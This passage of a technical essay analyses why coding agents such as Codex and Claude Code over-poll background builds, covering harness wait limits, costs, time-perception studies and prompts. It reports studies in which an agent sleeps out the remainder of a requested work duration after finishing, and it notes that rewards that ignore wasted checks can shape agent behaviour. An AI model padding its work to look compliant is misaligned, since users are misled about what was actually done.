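Codex is the easiest product to study here because its source code and change history are public. The code shows exactly what the limits were, but not how often agents reached them. None of the changes described below comes with a count of checks before and after.

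### Commands that never end

A blocking call works badly with a command that isn't supposed to finish. A development server, for example, runs a web application on the programmer's own machine until someone stops it. By early November 2025, SHAY5555-gif had reported in *Agent blocks indefinitely on long-running server processes, preventing continuation of workflow* that Codex 0.53 hung whenever it started such a server. In the simplest test case, the user asks Codex to start a small Python web server and then create a file called test.html. The server starts and the display counts up ("Working 10s", "Working 30s", "Working 60s"), but the file never appears. The user had to kill Codex, start the server in a separate terminal and ask again.

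This is only one user's report, but it is plausible, because a harness that waits for a command to finish will wait forever if the command never does.

OpenAI was already working on an alternative. *Unified execution*, a code change that introduced a non-blocking terminal tool as an experiment, was opened before the report about servers. GitHub numbers code changes and problem reports in a single sequence, and the change is number 3288 while the report is number 6083. The tool waited at most 60 seconds for output, then gave the model a session number for later calls while the command kept running, so an agent could start a server and go on to edit a file.

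Codex also hung when a command ended but a process it had started kept running and held the command's output channels open, because Codex waited for those channels to close. *Commit graph* (2025), a dated list of Codex changes, shows that the developer Eric Traut fixed this fault on November 12, 2025. He thought it had caused many of the reports.

### The Codex wait window

A later change, *chore: align unified_exec* (number 5442), split the experimental tool in two. The first, exec_command, starts a command and waits a while for output. If the command finishes in that time, the model receives the output and the exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. Otherwise, the model receives the output so far and a session number.

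The second half, write_stdin, sends text to a running command as if someone had typed it, waits, and returns the recent output. An agent can use it to answer a prompt such as "Continue? (y/n)". In Codex, an agent checks on a command by calling write_stdin with no text, a use the tool's description covers with the phrase "may be empty to poll".

Both tools take a parameter called yield_time_ms, the number of milliseconds to wait before control returns to the model. The command keeps running afterward. The experimental version called this parameter timeout_ms, which a model could easily mistake for the time after which the command is stopped. The documentation for *pi unified exec*, a separate tool with the same design, describes the wait as "not a process timeout".

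On November 13, 2025, OpenAI set the default waits to 10 seconds for exec_command and 250 milliseconds for write_stdin. A quarter of a second is reasonable for typing an answer and seeing the response, but far too short for checking on a build. Checks got the same default because an agent made them by calling write_stdin with no input. At one check every 250 milliseconds, covering twenty minutes would take 4,800 checks, but each model call takes a few seconds, so an agent would make only a few hundred.

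A week later, according to *Agent IDE* (2025), a copy of the Codex code, a developer made the tools return as soon as the process ends. Before that, they waited the new default of 10 seconds even for a trivial command that lists some files. The change also matters for polling, because asking for a long wait no longer delays the result. If the model asks for 30 seconds and the command ends after four, the tool returns after four. An agent that needs only the final result therefore has no reason to ask for less than the maximum.

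Output printed while a process is still running probably doesn't end the wait, since the function that does the waiting is called `collect_output_until_deadline`. If a build prints an error in its first few seconds and keeps going, the agent may not see the error until the wait ends. Catching such errors early is a reason for an agent to keep its waits short.

In January 2026, *chore: clamp min yield time for empty write_stdin* (number 9156) set a minimum wait of 5 seconds for an empty write_stdin, so the tool now waits that long even if the model asks for less. The maximum was 30 seconds by then. The change has no date, but *Commit graph* (2026) dates changes with nearby numbers to January 15. The minimum doesn't apply when the model sends text. One of Codex's own tests had polled with waits as short as 10 milliseconds, and the same change made it send the letter "x" each time instead of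 nothing. A model could get around the minimum in the same way, but it would be sending stray characters to a running build.

The explanation attached to this change is one line: "After evals, 0 impact on performance". OpenAI apparently ran its evaluations with the minimum in place and found that the agent did no worse, which suggests that checks less than 5 seconds apart weren't helping it complete tasks. But the line includes nothing about tokens or which evaluations OpenAI ran, and if the tasks contained few slow commands, the minimum would rarely have applied.

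The largest change came on February 19, 2026 (*Commit graph*, 2026), when *feat: add configurable write_stdin timeout* (number 12228) raised the maximum wait for an empty write_stdin from 30 seconds to 5 minutes and let users change it. When the model sends text, the maximum remains 30 seconds so that interactive programs stay responsive. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still gave 5 minutes as the default for empty calls in May 2026. Users can't set it below 5 seconds, but the change imposes no upper limit, so a user could raise it to 20 minutes and let one check cover the whole build.

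Windows users such as SHAY5555-gif may not have benefited at first, because in February Codex's tests still expected the new terminal tools to be off by default on Windows.

The table shows what each limit means for the twenty-minute build. The costs are for the agent in the earlier example, which runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, has 100,000 tokens of cached history and adds 250 tokens at each check.

| Wait per check | Role in Codex | Checks in 20 minutes | Cost |
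|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Minimum since January 2026 | 240 | $14.50 |
| 30 seconds | Maximum until February 2026 | 40 | $2.02 |
| 5 minutes | Default maximum since February 2026 | 4 | $0.19 |

The counts leave out the time that model calls take and the opening wait of exec_command, which covers the first 10 to 30 seconds.

Until February, this wait would have cost at least about $2 under these assumptions, however sensibly the model timed its checks. The new ceiling cut that minimum by about 90%. Checks on very long jobs still add up. A ten-hour training run needs 120 checks even at one every 5 minutes, which would cost about $6.50.

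A five-minute window fits easily within OpenAI's 30-minute cache. With Anthropic's default five-minute cache, it would be about the worst possible choice.

### What the limits leave to the model

Since February, the same build in Codex can take anywhere from 4 to 240 checks, depending on the wait the model sets. Raising the maximum wait did not by itself make any wait longer. If the model leaves out yield_time_ms, and the default of 250 milliseconds still applies, the tool rounds the wait up to 5 seconds. The agent then makes 240 checks, when it could have made 4 by using the maximum wait.

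The model also needs to be told that it can request a longer wait. The tool descriptions that change 5442 introduced define yield_time_ms as how long to wait for output, but they give no default, minimum or maximum for it. A model given only that text could reasonably request 10 or 30 seconds, because nothing in it indicates that 300 is possible. Adding the limits to the description would take one sentence.

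Whether an agent keeps waiting or ends its turn also depends on what happens to the process when the agent stops. In December 2025, OpenAI listed a change titled "close unified_exec at end of turn". Taken literally, this meant that a background build would be killed when the agent gave its final reply, as in Claude Code's non-interactive mode. Since exec_command alone could wait only 30 seconds, a long run of checks in a log from that period is weak evidence of how long the model was willing to wait.

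Codex has offered better support for waiting on helper agents than on terminal commands. Since January 2026, an agent has been able to wait for several helpers with one call. Checking on three of them separately would take three times as many calls. On the day OpenAI raised the terminal limit to 5 minutes, it also made Codex notify the main agent when a helper finishes. The description of the notification change doesn't mention terminal commands.

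OpenAI seems to have considered going further. Also on February 19, a developer added a "no timeout mode" for the terminal tools and withdrew it four minutes later, according to *Commit graph*, which gives no reason. A later change, *Support waiting for code_mode sessions*, added the exec_wait tool for one of Codex's other ways of running code. Its default wait is 10 seconds, forty times the November default for write_stdin. Because exec_wait is only for waiting, OpenAI could choose its default for that purpose alone.

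### Longer waits in Claude Code

Claude Code's default wait is much longer. According to Anthropic, a shell command may run for two minutes by default before control returns to the model, and Claude can request up to ten. Users can change both limits. The twenty-minute build exceeds the standard maximum, but if a user raised it to half an hour, Claude could wait for the whole build in one blocking call. With a five-minute cache, though, the history would expire before the build finished, which costs about a dollar in the earlier example.

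When a command reaches its time limit, Claude Code normally lets it continue in the background. Claude receives a message with the limit, a task number, and the location of the file that collects the output. Claude can also start a command in the background, which makes sense for a server or a build that is expected to be slow.

Claude Code stops some commands at the limit instead of moving them:

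- commands that begin with "sleep", the standard instruction to pause
- commands that run the version-control program git
- compound commands that Claude Code can't fully break down into simple ones

The last group can include an ordinary build. Programmers often pass a build's output through a second program, for example to save a copy, and add a short expression to recover the build's own exit code. Anthropic gives such an expression as an example of something Claude Code can't break down. A twenty-minute build written that way would stop after two minutes, or ten at most. The agent would have to start it again, so a small detail in the command could cost more than many checks.

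The rule about "sleep" limits another way of waiting, in which an agent pauses and then looks at the output. Under the standard limits, each pause lasts at most ten minutes, so a twenty-minute wait takes at least two pauses, or ten if Claude never asks for more than the two-minute default. The exceptions could also affect shell loops like the 27 that Yang and colleagues found among timed-out commands, although their logs may come from a version with different rules.

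Claude Code has a dedicated tool, TaskOutput, for retrieving a background command's output, but Anthropic now discourages its use and recommends the ordinary file-reading tool instead. Reading a file returns immediately, with no equivalent of Codex's 5-second minimum wait, so a model could reread the file as fast as it can make calls.

A log file also doesn't reliably show whether a command is still running. If the last line is hours old, the process may have died, or it may be doing something that prints nothing. Reading the file works well when the harness separately notifies the model that the command has ended, as Claude Code does, because the model then needs the file only to check progress. Without the notification, this design would be worse than Codex's, because the model could check the file without limit and still be unable to tell whether the command had ended.

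When Claude schedules the next run of a recurring task, Anthropic requires that run to be between one minute and one hour away. The task can therefore run at most twenty times during a twenty-minute wait.

In Cursor, by contrast, the model could not lengthen the wait at all. In February 2026, Artemonim asked in *Gemini 3 Flash can't change its console timeout* for the agent to be able to set its own time limit on terminal commands. The reply on Cursor's forum was that this is "a system limit" that no prompt can change. In another thread, *Timeout setting on terminal/shell Agent tool*, a different user had written project rules that allowed 25 minutes for a set of automated checks. The reply there was that rules cannot override the limit either, though the team was considering making it configurable. A model that follows such a rule can therefore still get control back too early.

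### The command that never finished

A wait window matters only if the tool eventually reports that the wait is over. Google's Antigravity has a design much like Codex's. The model starts a command with the run_command tool and sets WaitMsBeforeAsync, the time to wait before the command moves to the background. If the command is still running after that, the model gets an identifier, which it can pass to the command_status tool to check progress.

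A user's report on Google's developer forum, titled *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands*, describes how this fails:

1. The agent starts a command that takes longer than WaitMsBeforeAsync, so the command moves to the background.
2. The command finishes. The user can see its output in the terminal, with the prompt ready for the next command.
3. The agent calls command_status, which returns "RUNNING" and no output.
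4. The agent calls it again and gets the same answer.
5. This continues until the user cancels.

The user reported that the agent spent five to ten minutes or more in this loop, several times in a session. Each time, the user had to cancel, copy the output from the terminal, paste it into the conversation and tell the agent to continue. Once Antigravity had lost track of a command, it never recovered. The same kind of command sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and the user could not identify what triggered the fault.

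Another tool, read_terminal, returned empty output for the same command, perhaps because it relied on the same faulty record. Antigravity's list of running commands filled up with commands that had finished long before, some marked as running for more than six hours.

The user gives no log or version number, and the cause is unknown. But the earlier complaint about completed Antigravity tasks that "remain Running" describes the same error, so a single faulty installation is probably not the cause.

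In a log, this would look like severe over-eager polling, but the model's behaviour is hard to fault. Many slow commands print nothing for minutes, so "running, no output" is a plausible status, and a model relying on the tool should keep waiting. Checking less often would use fewer tokens, but the model would be just as stuck because the status can never change.

The model could stop waiting only by checking whether the tool was right. It might detect that a two-minute test had apparently been running for six hours, then query the operating system for the processes that were still running. A harness could also run this query before each reply, which is roughly what the user asked for and would be more reliable than depending on the model to detect the problem.

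### What a status reply should contain

A check is worth making only if the reply helps the model decide what to do next. Most importantly, the reply should include the state of the process, which the harness should get from the operating system, since it records when a process ends. The hang that Traut fixed happened because Codex inferred the state from the output, treating an open output channel as a sign that the command had not finished. The first version of *Unified execution* instead had a separate routine that waited for the process itself and set a flag when it exited, whatever happened to the output.

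Tools should also report how a command ended, not just whether it is running or finished. It may have succeeded, failed, reached a time limit or been cancelled by the user. After a timeout, the agent might try again with a longer limit, but after a cancellation it should probably stop and ask. Cursor's staff mentioned a planned fix to distinguish timeouts more clearly from a "user abort", which suggests that its harness had been confusing the two.

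The reply should also include how long the process has been running. Codex's reply has a wall_time_seconds field, but the code for write_stdin restarts the clock at each call, so the figure seems to cover only the latest wait. After ten checks of 30 seconds, the model would have to add up ten readings of "30" to learn that five minutes had passed. When Claude Code moves a command to the background, its message gives the time limit, and therefore the time elapsed so far. Later readings of the log file don't give the elapsed time unless the command prints it.

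Output is the part of a reply most likely to use many tokens. Codex returns recent output, so the model doesn't get old lines again as it would by rereading a whole log file. But new output can also be long. Codex allows 10,000 tokens per reply by default, a hundred times what the cost example assumed, so four checks on a noisy build could add 40,000 tokens. *pi unified exec* cuts long output to 50 kilobytes or 2,000 lines and adds a note of which lines these are and where to find the full log. Including the time of the last output would also help the agent distinguish a build that printed something four seconds ago from one that has been silent for fifteen minutes.

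None of the replies described here includes a suggested time for the next check, although the harness could often estimate one. If the same build took nineteen minutes yesterday and has been running for six today, the next useful check is in about thirteen minutes. Web servers have long been able to send a "Retry-After" value for this purpose, and the Tasks feature of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has a field for a suggested polling interval.

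For the twenty-minute build, a good reply might read: "Running for 6 min 10 s. Last output 4 s ago: compiled 212 of 640 files. The previous build took 19 min. Check again in 13 min." Such an estimate can be wrong because compilers often reuse earlier work. A build may take one minute after a small edit and thirty after a change to a central file. The suggested wait should therefore end early if the process does, as Codex's waits do, and the model should be free to ignore the suggestion.

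At the prices in the earlier example, adding 50 tokens of extra text to a reply on Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 0.05 cents, while a check costs at least 2.85 cents. The extra text would pay for itself if it prevented about one check in fifty.

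## Does the model know how long it has been waiting?

Codex lets the model wait up to five minutes per check, but the model has to choose how long. It may choose badly because a language model processes text and has no clock. Unless the history records the time, it can't distinguish three seconds of waiting from three minutes. It may also have a poor idea of how long the build will take. Without knowing either, it has no good reason to choose five minutes over five seconds.

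The essay *coding agents sense of time* connects agents' sense of time to polling. It contrasts a record of real durations in a project with the model's "trained-on prior about how long things take for humans". It recommends tools that make checking unnecessary, rather than relying on the model to resist "the urge to check".

This explanation predicts excessive polling only if the model underestimates how long a task will take or overestimates how long it has waited. A model that expects the twenty-minute build to take two minutes will check too early, and so will one that has waited one minute but judges that fifteen have passed. The opposite errors lead to too few checks. A model that expects the build to take eighty minutes may sleep for all eighty and learn the result an hour late.

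### Forecasts are usually too long

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, more often guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

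GPT-5 also had to pick the slower task in 11 pairs where the task labelled as harder finished sooner, and it was right twice. Some pairs differed by less than a second, which is too little to matter for scheduling, but a score so far below the half expected from guessing suggests that GPT-5 was judging duration by apparent difficulty.

Newer agents make smaller errors, mostly in the same direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, assembled 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including coding, office work, research and exam questions. They asked three agents to forecast how long each task would take, then ran the tasks separately with no time limit. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes. The median run took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, 10 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, also in Codex. Between 63% and 83% of each agent's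 forecasts were too high. The typical miss was a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. (These are geometric means, which count double the true time and half of it as equally large misses.)

It isn't clear that any of this carries over to builds. The agents were predicting how long their own work would take, which depends partly on how fast the provider runs the model. As Garikaparthi points out, a model may have learned how long a task takes a person, but it has no access to its own speed. Build times are probably easier to learn, because people post build logs online. If the bias did carry over, agents would wait too long, but Maldaner and colleagues observed the opposite, with agents sleeping for five seconds at a time.

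### Reading the time off the history

Models can overestimate or underestimate how much time has passed. When Garikaparthi asked models how long a reply had just taken, without giving them any timestamps, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for replies that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for replies that took 19. In longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o underestimated the time. Four of its six runs lasted just over ten minutes, and it estimated about thirty seconds or less for each of them.

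A coding agent usually has more clues to how much time has passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its own run had taken, removing information in stages. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. With only the session's history, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Every history they examined contained some trace of time, such as the duration of a test run or the dates in a file listing. Once they removed these traces, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6.

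That last step also removed the models' hidden reasoning, so the missing times may not account for the whole increase. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from exam questions, which involve little tool use. Without those questions, the models' estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. A history of tool calls therefore gives a rough idea of the time even when it contains no times.

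The agents may have been judging elapsed time by the amount of activity. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of visible events in a Claude Code history correlated with its runtime at 0.91, slightly better than the agent's own estimates did (0.86). In Codex the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. These correlations don't establish that the agents count events, but if they do, their estimates would be least reliable while waiting. A twenty-minute blocking call adds one tool call to the history, while twenty checks at three-second intervals add twenty in a minute. A model judging by activity would think the minute of checks was the longer wait, and each needless check would make the build seem more overdue, though nobody has tested this.

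The history often shows the length of the wait anyway, since an agent that asks for a five-second pause can read that number in its own request. This makes the time-blindness explanation rather weak for Codex, where the model sets each wait, and for the agents that chose to sleep for five or ten seconds. The explanation is stronger where a tool returns at once and prints no time, as when Claude rereads a log file.

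### Working for a set time

The main experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents can control how long they work. The researchers added an instruction to each task to work for a set time, such as a full 5 minutes or a full 2 hours. Each agent attempted each task once at each of three lengths, with each length typically four times the previous one. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's environment measured each run. The agents could check the time themselves, and nothing forced them to stop when the requested time ran out.

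| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

Fable ran over on 79% of the requests for the shortest times and stopped early on 89% of those for the longest. It mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long the user had asked it to work.

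Since Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two in Codex, the harness might have caused the gap. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. They compared the slopes of runtime against request within each task, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 means doubling the request doubles the runtime, and a slope of 0 means the request doesn't affect the runtime.

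| | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Gap between the models | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Changing the harness moved each model's slope by about 0.15, while the gap between their slopes stayed at about 0.7. The swapped runs used a different provider, OpenRouter, but repeating some of Fable's original runs through OpenRouter changed its slope by only 0.06. The harness did affect precision. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 61% of its runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, where all its misses were late. The change of provider may explain part of that drop.

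This is good evidence that models respond very differently to a requested duration, but weaker evidence that Fable can't tell the time, because it had a clock it could have used. On open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, its slope was 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the other benchmarks. So it can work longer when there is more to do, and may stop once it judges a task finished.

One run does look like real time-blindness. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable in Codex reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the time, which it said it was doing to keep to the requested length. It answered at 15 minutes. It had started counting from its first clock reading and left out the ten minutes it had already spent.

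In another run, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed. This is polling, though of a clock rather than a build, and Fable did it even though it had access to the exact time.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of Astra's runs from timestamped logs. In 14 of them, Astra appeared to finish the task and then run an explicit sleep command. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. Sleeping through the remaining time isn't what the user asked for, but it shows that a current model can let time pass when it has a reason to. The count doesn't show whether Astra slept once or in many short stretches during a run. Astra also knew when to stop because the user had specified the duration. For a build, it would have to forecast the duration itself, and its forecasts were no better than Fable's.

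### Deciding when to look again

An agent polling a background process must decide whether to rely on its last result or get a new one. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar choice with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations on subjects from tax rules to live auctions. In each, an agent has already looked something up with a tool, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer. The agent can reply from that result or call the tool again.

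Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the delay before the last message. The delays average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for a fast-changing subject, and three minutes, three days and three months for a slow-changing one. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases where the answer was clear.

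Each model's score is the average of two rates: how often it called the tool when people thought it should, and how often it refrained when people thought it shouldn't. A model that always or never calls the tool scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions then look identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

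The gain was small because timestamps made most models call tools more often in general, including when people thought the old result was still good. Cheng and colleagues also tried stating the delay outright, as in "2 minutes passed", so that the model didn't have to subtract one time from another. This added nothing for most models and one to four percentage points for a few. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before acting mentioned the timestamps they were given in fewer than 4% of cases.

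Cheng and colleagues also found that models called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the delays were similar. They suggest that models treat the number of messages as a sign that information has gone stale. This fits the idea that an agent judges time by activity, and a polling agent lengthens its own history with every check.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on the human judgments greatly improved all five small models Cheng and colleagues tried. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. The test also differs from polling because the user's message arrives after a fixed delay, so the model never decides how long to wait.

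### Choosing how long to sleep

She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, did let models make that decision. In their simulation, an agent has just sent a command to a computing cluster, and the job runs in the background for an average of 35, 45 or 55 seconds, depending on the command. The agent can sleep for a time it chooses or check whether the job is done, and the check returns only "pending" or "done". The agent then moves on to another command, with a record of how long it slept and how often it checked in earlier rounds.

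The score is the number of checks multiplied by e^(d/T), where d is the delay between the end of the job and the check that discovers it, and T is the length of the job. Lower scores are better. A single check that comes 45 seconds late on a 45-second job scores about 2.7, while two checks score 2 if the second comes just as the job ends. A single check therefore scores better than those two only if its delay is less than about 69% of the job's length.

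GPT-5.1 scored well from the first round. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with waits that were too long and shortened them as they saw results. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which happened to be long enough for all three jobs.

In a longer run of 24 rounds, Kimi K2 first guessed 60 seconds for the job that averaged 55, 90 seconds for the one that averaged 45, and 120 seconds for the one that averaged 35. These guesses ranked the jobs in reverse order of length, but each was long enough that the model needed only one check per job. By round 21 it had cut its wait for the 45-second job from 90 seconds to 45.

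Much of this behavior came from the instructions, which warned that checking too early would cause "serious accidents", made a single check the main goal, and told the model to start with a cautious guess and then reduce it by 10% to 20% at a time. The experiment therefore can't show how models wait when nobody has told them to avoid extra checks. The jobs were also simulated and short, and a five-second sleep is a smaller misjudgment for a 45-second job than for a twenty-minute build.

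### Does a poor sense of time cause over-eager polling?

These experiments show that models estimate durations badly when the history lacks time cues, that they differ widely in how closely they follow a requested duration, and that many older models made little use of time information when they had it. None of the experiments measures how often an agent checks on a real background process, so it is an assumption that these weaknesses make agents check too often.

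Kimi K2's first three rounds are the best reason to doubt that poor time estimates cause over-checking. Its estimates were poor, but it didn't over-check, because it had instructions to avoid checks and so guessed high. A model that can't predict how long a build will take can either wait longer or check more often. Its choice depends on whether it treats waiting too long or checking too often as the worse mistake, which may depend more on its instructions and training than on its ability to estimate time.

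How often a model checks also depends on the tool it has. In the web-monitoring tasks of Maldaner and colleagues, the same model, GPT-5.4, made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with a sleep tool and 6 with a tool that monitored the page for it. It responded to changes only slightly faster with the sleep tool, after a median of 42 seconds rather than 52.

Some evidence points the other way. With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 both checked too often and gave up too early, and a model that overestimated how long it had been waiting would do both. But so would a model that was merely inclined to finish the task. To distinguish these explanations, someone could give one agent the same slow build many times, print the elapsed time in half of the status replies, and count the checks. If the agent checks too often because it misjudges how long it has waited, printing the time should reduce the checks.

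### What a clock can fix

According to *Time-Aware Agents* (2026), a version of Codex released in June 2026 can insert the current time before model calls and lets the model look up the time with a tool.

Models can check the time when they need it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents resumed a conversation after a break. The four agents with visible reasoning called a clock tool in 93.5% of their replies when the user's message gave no date, and in 17.9% when it did. A fifth agent called it once in 42 replies. But a user returning after a long break is an obvious reason to check the date, and a process status of "still running" may not be.

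A clock can reliably show the model only how long it has waited so far. The elapsed-time tool that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko provided made estimates almost exact. To choose the next wait, the model also needs an idea of how long the build usually takes, and it has to act on both numbers. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may not do so. In their test, timestamps made most models call tools more often, so a clock could increase the number of checks.

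The status reply is the best place to report elapsed time, because a separate clock tool needs a model call for each reading, and an agent can poll the clock as Fable did.

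## Do instructions and training push models to keep checking?

An agent's instructions and training may affect whether it waits longer or checks more often. Companies publish some of their instructions but disclose much less about training.

### Instructions to persist

OpenAI's prompting guides discourage agents from stopping before a task is done. *Using GPT-6.2* includes a sample prompt with the lines "persist until you've completed the task the user asked for" and "Avoid stopping to end the turn while the task is incomplete". The *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers the older GPT-5.3-Codex, has a prompt with the line "Persist until the task is fully handled end-to-end within the current turn". The same prompt forbids the agent from finishing while any part of its plan is still in progress.

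If an agent has started the twenty-minute build in the background and has no other work, ending its turn would leave the task unfinished, but continuing the turn requires another tool call. If no tool can wait for the whole build, the agent can follow these instructions only by checking repeatedly.

The system message for codex-1, the model behind Codex at its launch, was more direct. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reprints it, including the instruction "Wait for all terminal commands to be completed (or terminate them) before finishing". The message also required the agent to run every automated check listed in a project's instruction file, even after changing only the documentation, so a trivial edit could lead to a long wait.

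In a 2025 guide for older Claude models, Anthropic suggested telling the model to "Always be as persistent and autonomous as possible" and not to stop early "due to token budget concerns". These instructions were for harnesses that automatically summarize a long history, so the concern was running out of space in the context window, not money. An agent could still take them to mean that token use doesn't matter.

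Developers have good reason to write such instructions, because agents also stop too soon. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when it isn't sure what the user wants. OpenAI tuned the GPT-5.3-Codex prompt on internal tests of correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and "bias for action". That list doesn't include cost, so a prompt that doubled the number of status checks might have scored just as well.

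The persistence instructions can explain why an agent polls instead of ending its turn, but not why it checks every three seconds. In Codex, four waits of five minutes satisfy these instructions as well as 240 waits of five seconds do. OpenAI's guidance also includes some grounds for stopping. The GPT-6.2 prompt allows the agent to consult the user when it is "concretely blocked", which arguably describes an agent with nothing to do until a build finishes. The GPT-5.3-Codex prompt warns against "excessive looping or repetition", though its examples are rereading and re-editing files. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends defining "stopping rules" for long-running work. A developer whose harness sends notifications could resolve the conflict between persisting and stopping with one sentence that permits the agent to end its turn while a background job runs.

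### The "babysit" command

Users can create the same problem with their own instructions. The developer who wrote Kilo's post had a slash command called /ship, a saved prompt that runs when the user types its name. It came from the four words "commit, push, pr, babysit". The agent saved the code changes, uploaded them and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the project. It then watched the CI pipeline and dealt with comments from automated reviewers. The four words don't specify how often to check or when to give up.

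All the developer's agents together cost $800 on one day, but the post's title attributes $800 a day to this command. The post breaks down only the developer's three most expensive sessions and doesn't give their dates. The last column below is the cost divided by the number of requests.

| Session | Requests | Longest history | Cost | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 283 | 917,000 tokens | $101.65 | 36 cents |
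| B | 274 | 1.1 million tokens | $132.96 | 49 cents |
| C | 496 | 1.3 million tokens | $182.99 | 37 cents |

Session C is the only one of the three sessions whose cost the developer blames on the watching. The command started after about 151 minutes, and for the next 80 minutes most of the agent's calls fetched the CI status or logs. Session C had about 218 more requests than the average of the other two, which would cost about $80 at session C's average price per request. The developer estimates that a watch loop could triple the cost of a session, which would put the loop's share of session C at about $122. Both figures are far below $800, but the developer used the command every day, so it may have added to the cost of other sessions.

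Those 218 requests over 80 minutes average one every 22 seconds. Some of them probably did useful work, such as fixing a failed test.

The large number of requests in session C explains its extra cost better than the growing history and cache expiry that the developer blames. Its requests cost about the same as those in session A and less than those in session B, so rereading old checks can't have made them unusually expensive on average. A five-minute cache would also rarely have expired between requests 22 seconds apart, unless they came in bursts.

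Kilo sells a coding agent, and the post includes no logs. The post recommends webhooks, which are messages that one service sends another when something happens, and a reader pointed out in a comment that Kilo's own product has a feature of that name. The account may still be true, and the agent's behavior is what one would expect from the word "babysit", but the $800 a day figure doesn't measure what polling costs.

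### Instructions not to poll

Some developers now write instructions against polling. OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, the documentation for an agent that can run shell commands, recommends starting a long job once and relying on "automatic completion wake", a notification that the job has finished. It advises against using sleep loops or repeated polling to schedule later work.

As an exception to this advice, OpenClaw allows polling when notifications are off or when the agent needs to confirm that a command succeeded without printing anything. By default, OpenClaw notifies the agent when a background command ends, unless the command succeeds silently. An agent that waited for a notification after such a command would never get one. To follow the advice correctly, the agent has to know the settings and guess whether the command will print anything.

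Anthropic has similar instructions in Claude Code. Piebald, a company that makes a rival developer tool, extracted more than 500 pieces of text from a June 2026 version and lists them in *Claude Code System Prompts*. According to its summaries, one piece instructs Claude to wait for a notification instead of polling background tasks, another limits sleeps to between one and five seconds, and a third recommends using a command that checks for the result instead of a plain sleep.

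The limit on sleeps could sometimes increase polling. If the slow build runs on a remote CI service, Claude Code may have no process of its own to watch, and so couldn't notify the agent when the build finishes. An agent that slept for at most five seconds at a time would then check at least 240 times in twenty minutes, which would cost about $8.30 in the earlier Fable 5.2 example. Anthropic may have intended the limit for shorter waits, such as waiting for a server to start. Claude Code also includes many of these pieces only under certain conditions, so an agent might see one rule without the others.

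Claude Code can also push Claude to keep its turn open. Users can set a condition for stopping, and Piebald lists a reminder that makes this condition Claude's directive until it is met. If the condition were that all tests pass, Claude would have to keep its turn open through a twenty-minute test run.

OpenAI added a warning about polling to Codex in a code change titled *fix: attempt to reduce high cpu usage when using collab* (number 9776). Judging by its number, the change dates from between mid-January and mid-February 2026. It concerns waiting for helper agents, not terminal commands. It adds "Do not busy-poll" to the main agent's prompt and "prefer longer waits" to the description of the waiting tool, which also gives the default, minimum and maximum wait. The title suggests that very short waits were causing heavy processor use, which is some evidence that agents had chosen them.

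None of these sources reports how often agents checked before and after the wording changed. For prompt changes in general, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Fable 5 "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. If those evaluations score only the finished code, they would miss an increase in polling, so the result doesn't show that instructions against polling are unnecessary.

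### A reward that ignores the number of checks

Training could make an agent check too often even if nothing in its prompt encourages it to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the task was finished, useless checks don't lower it.

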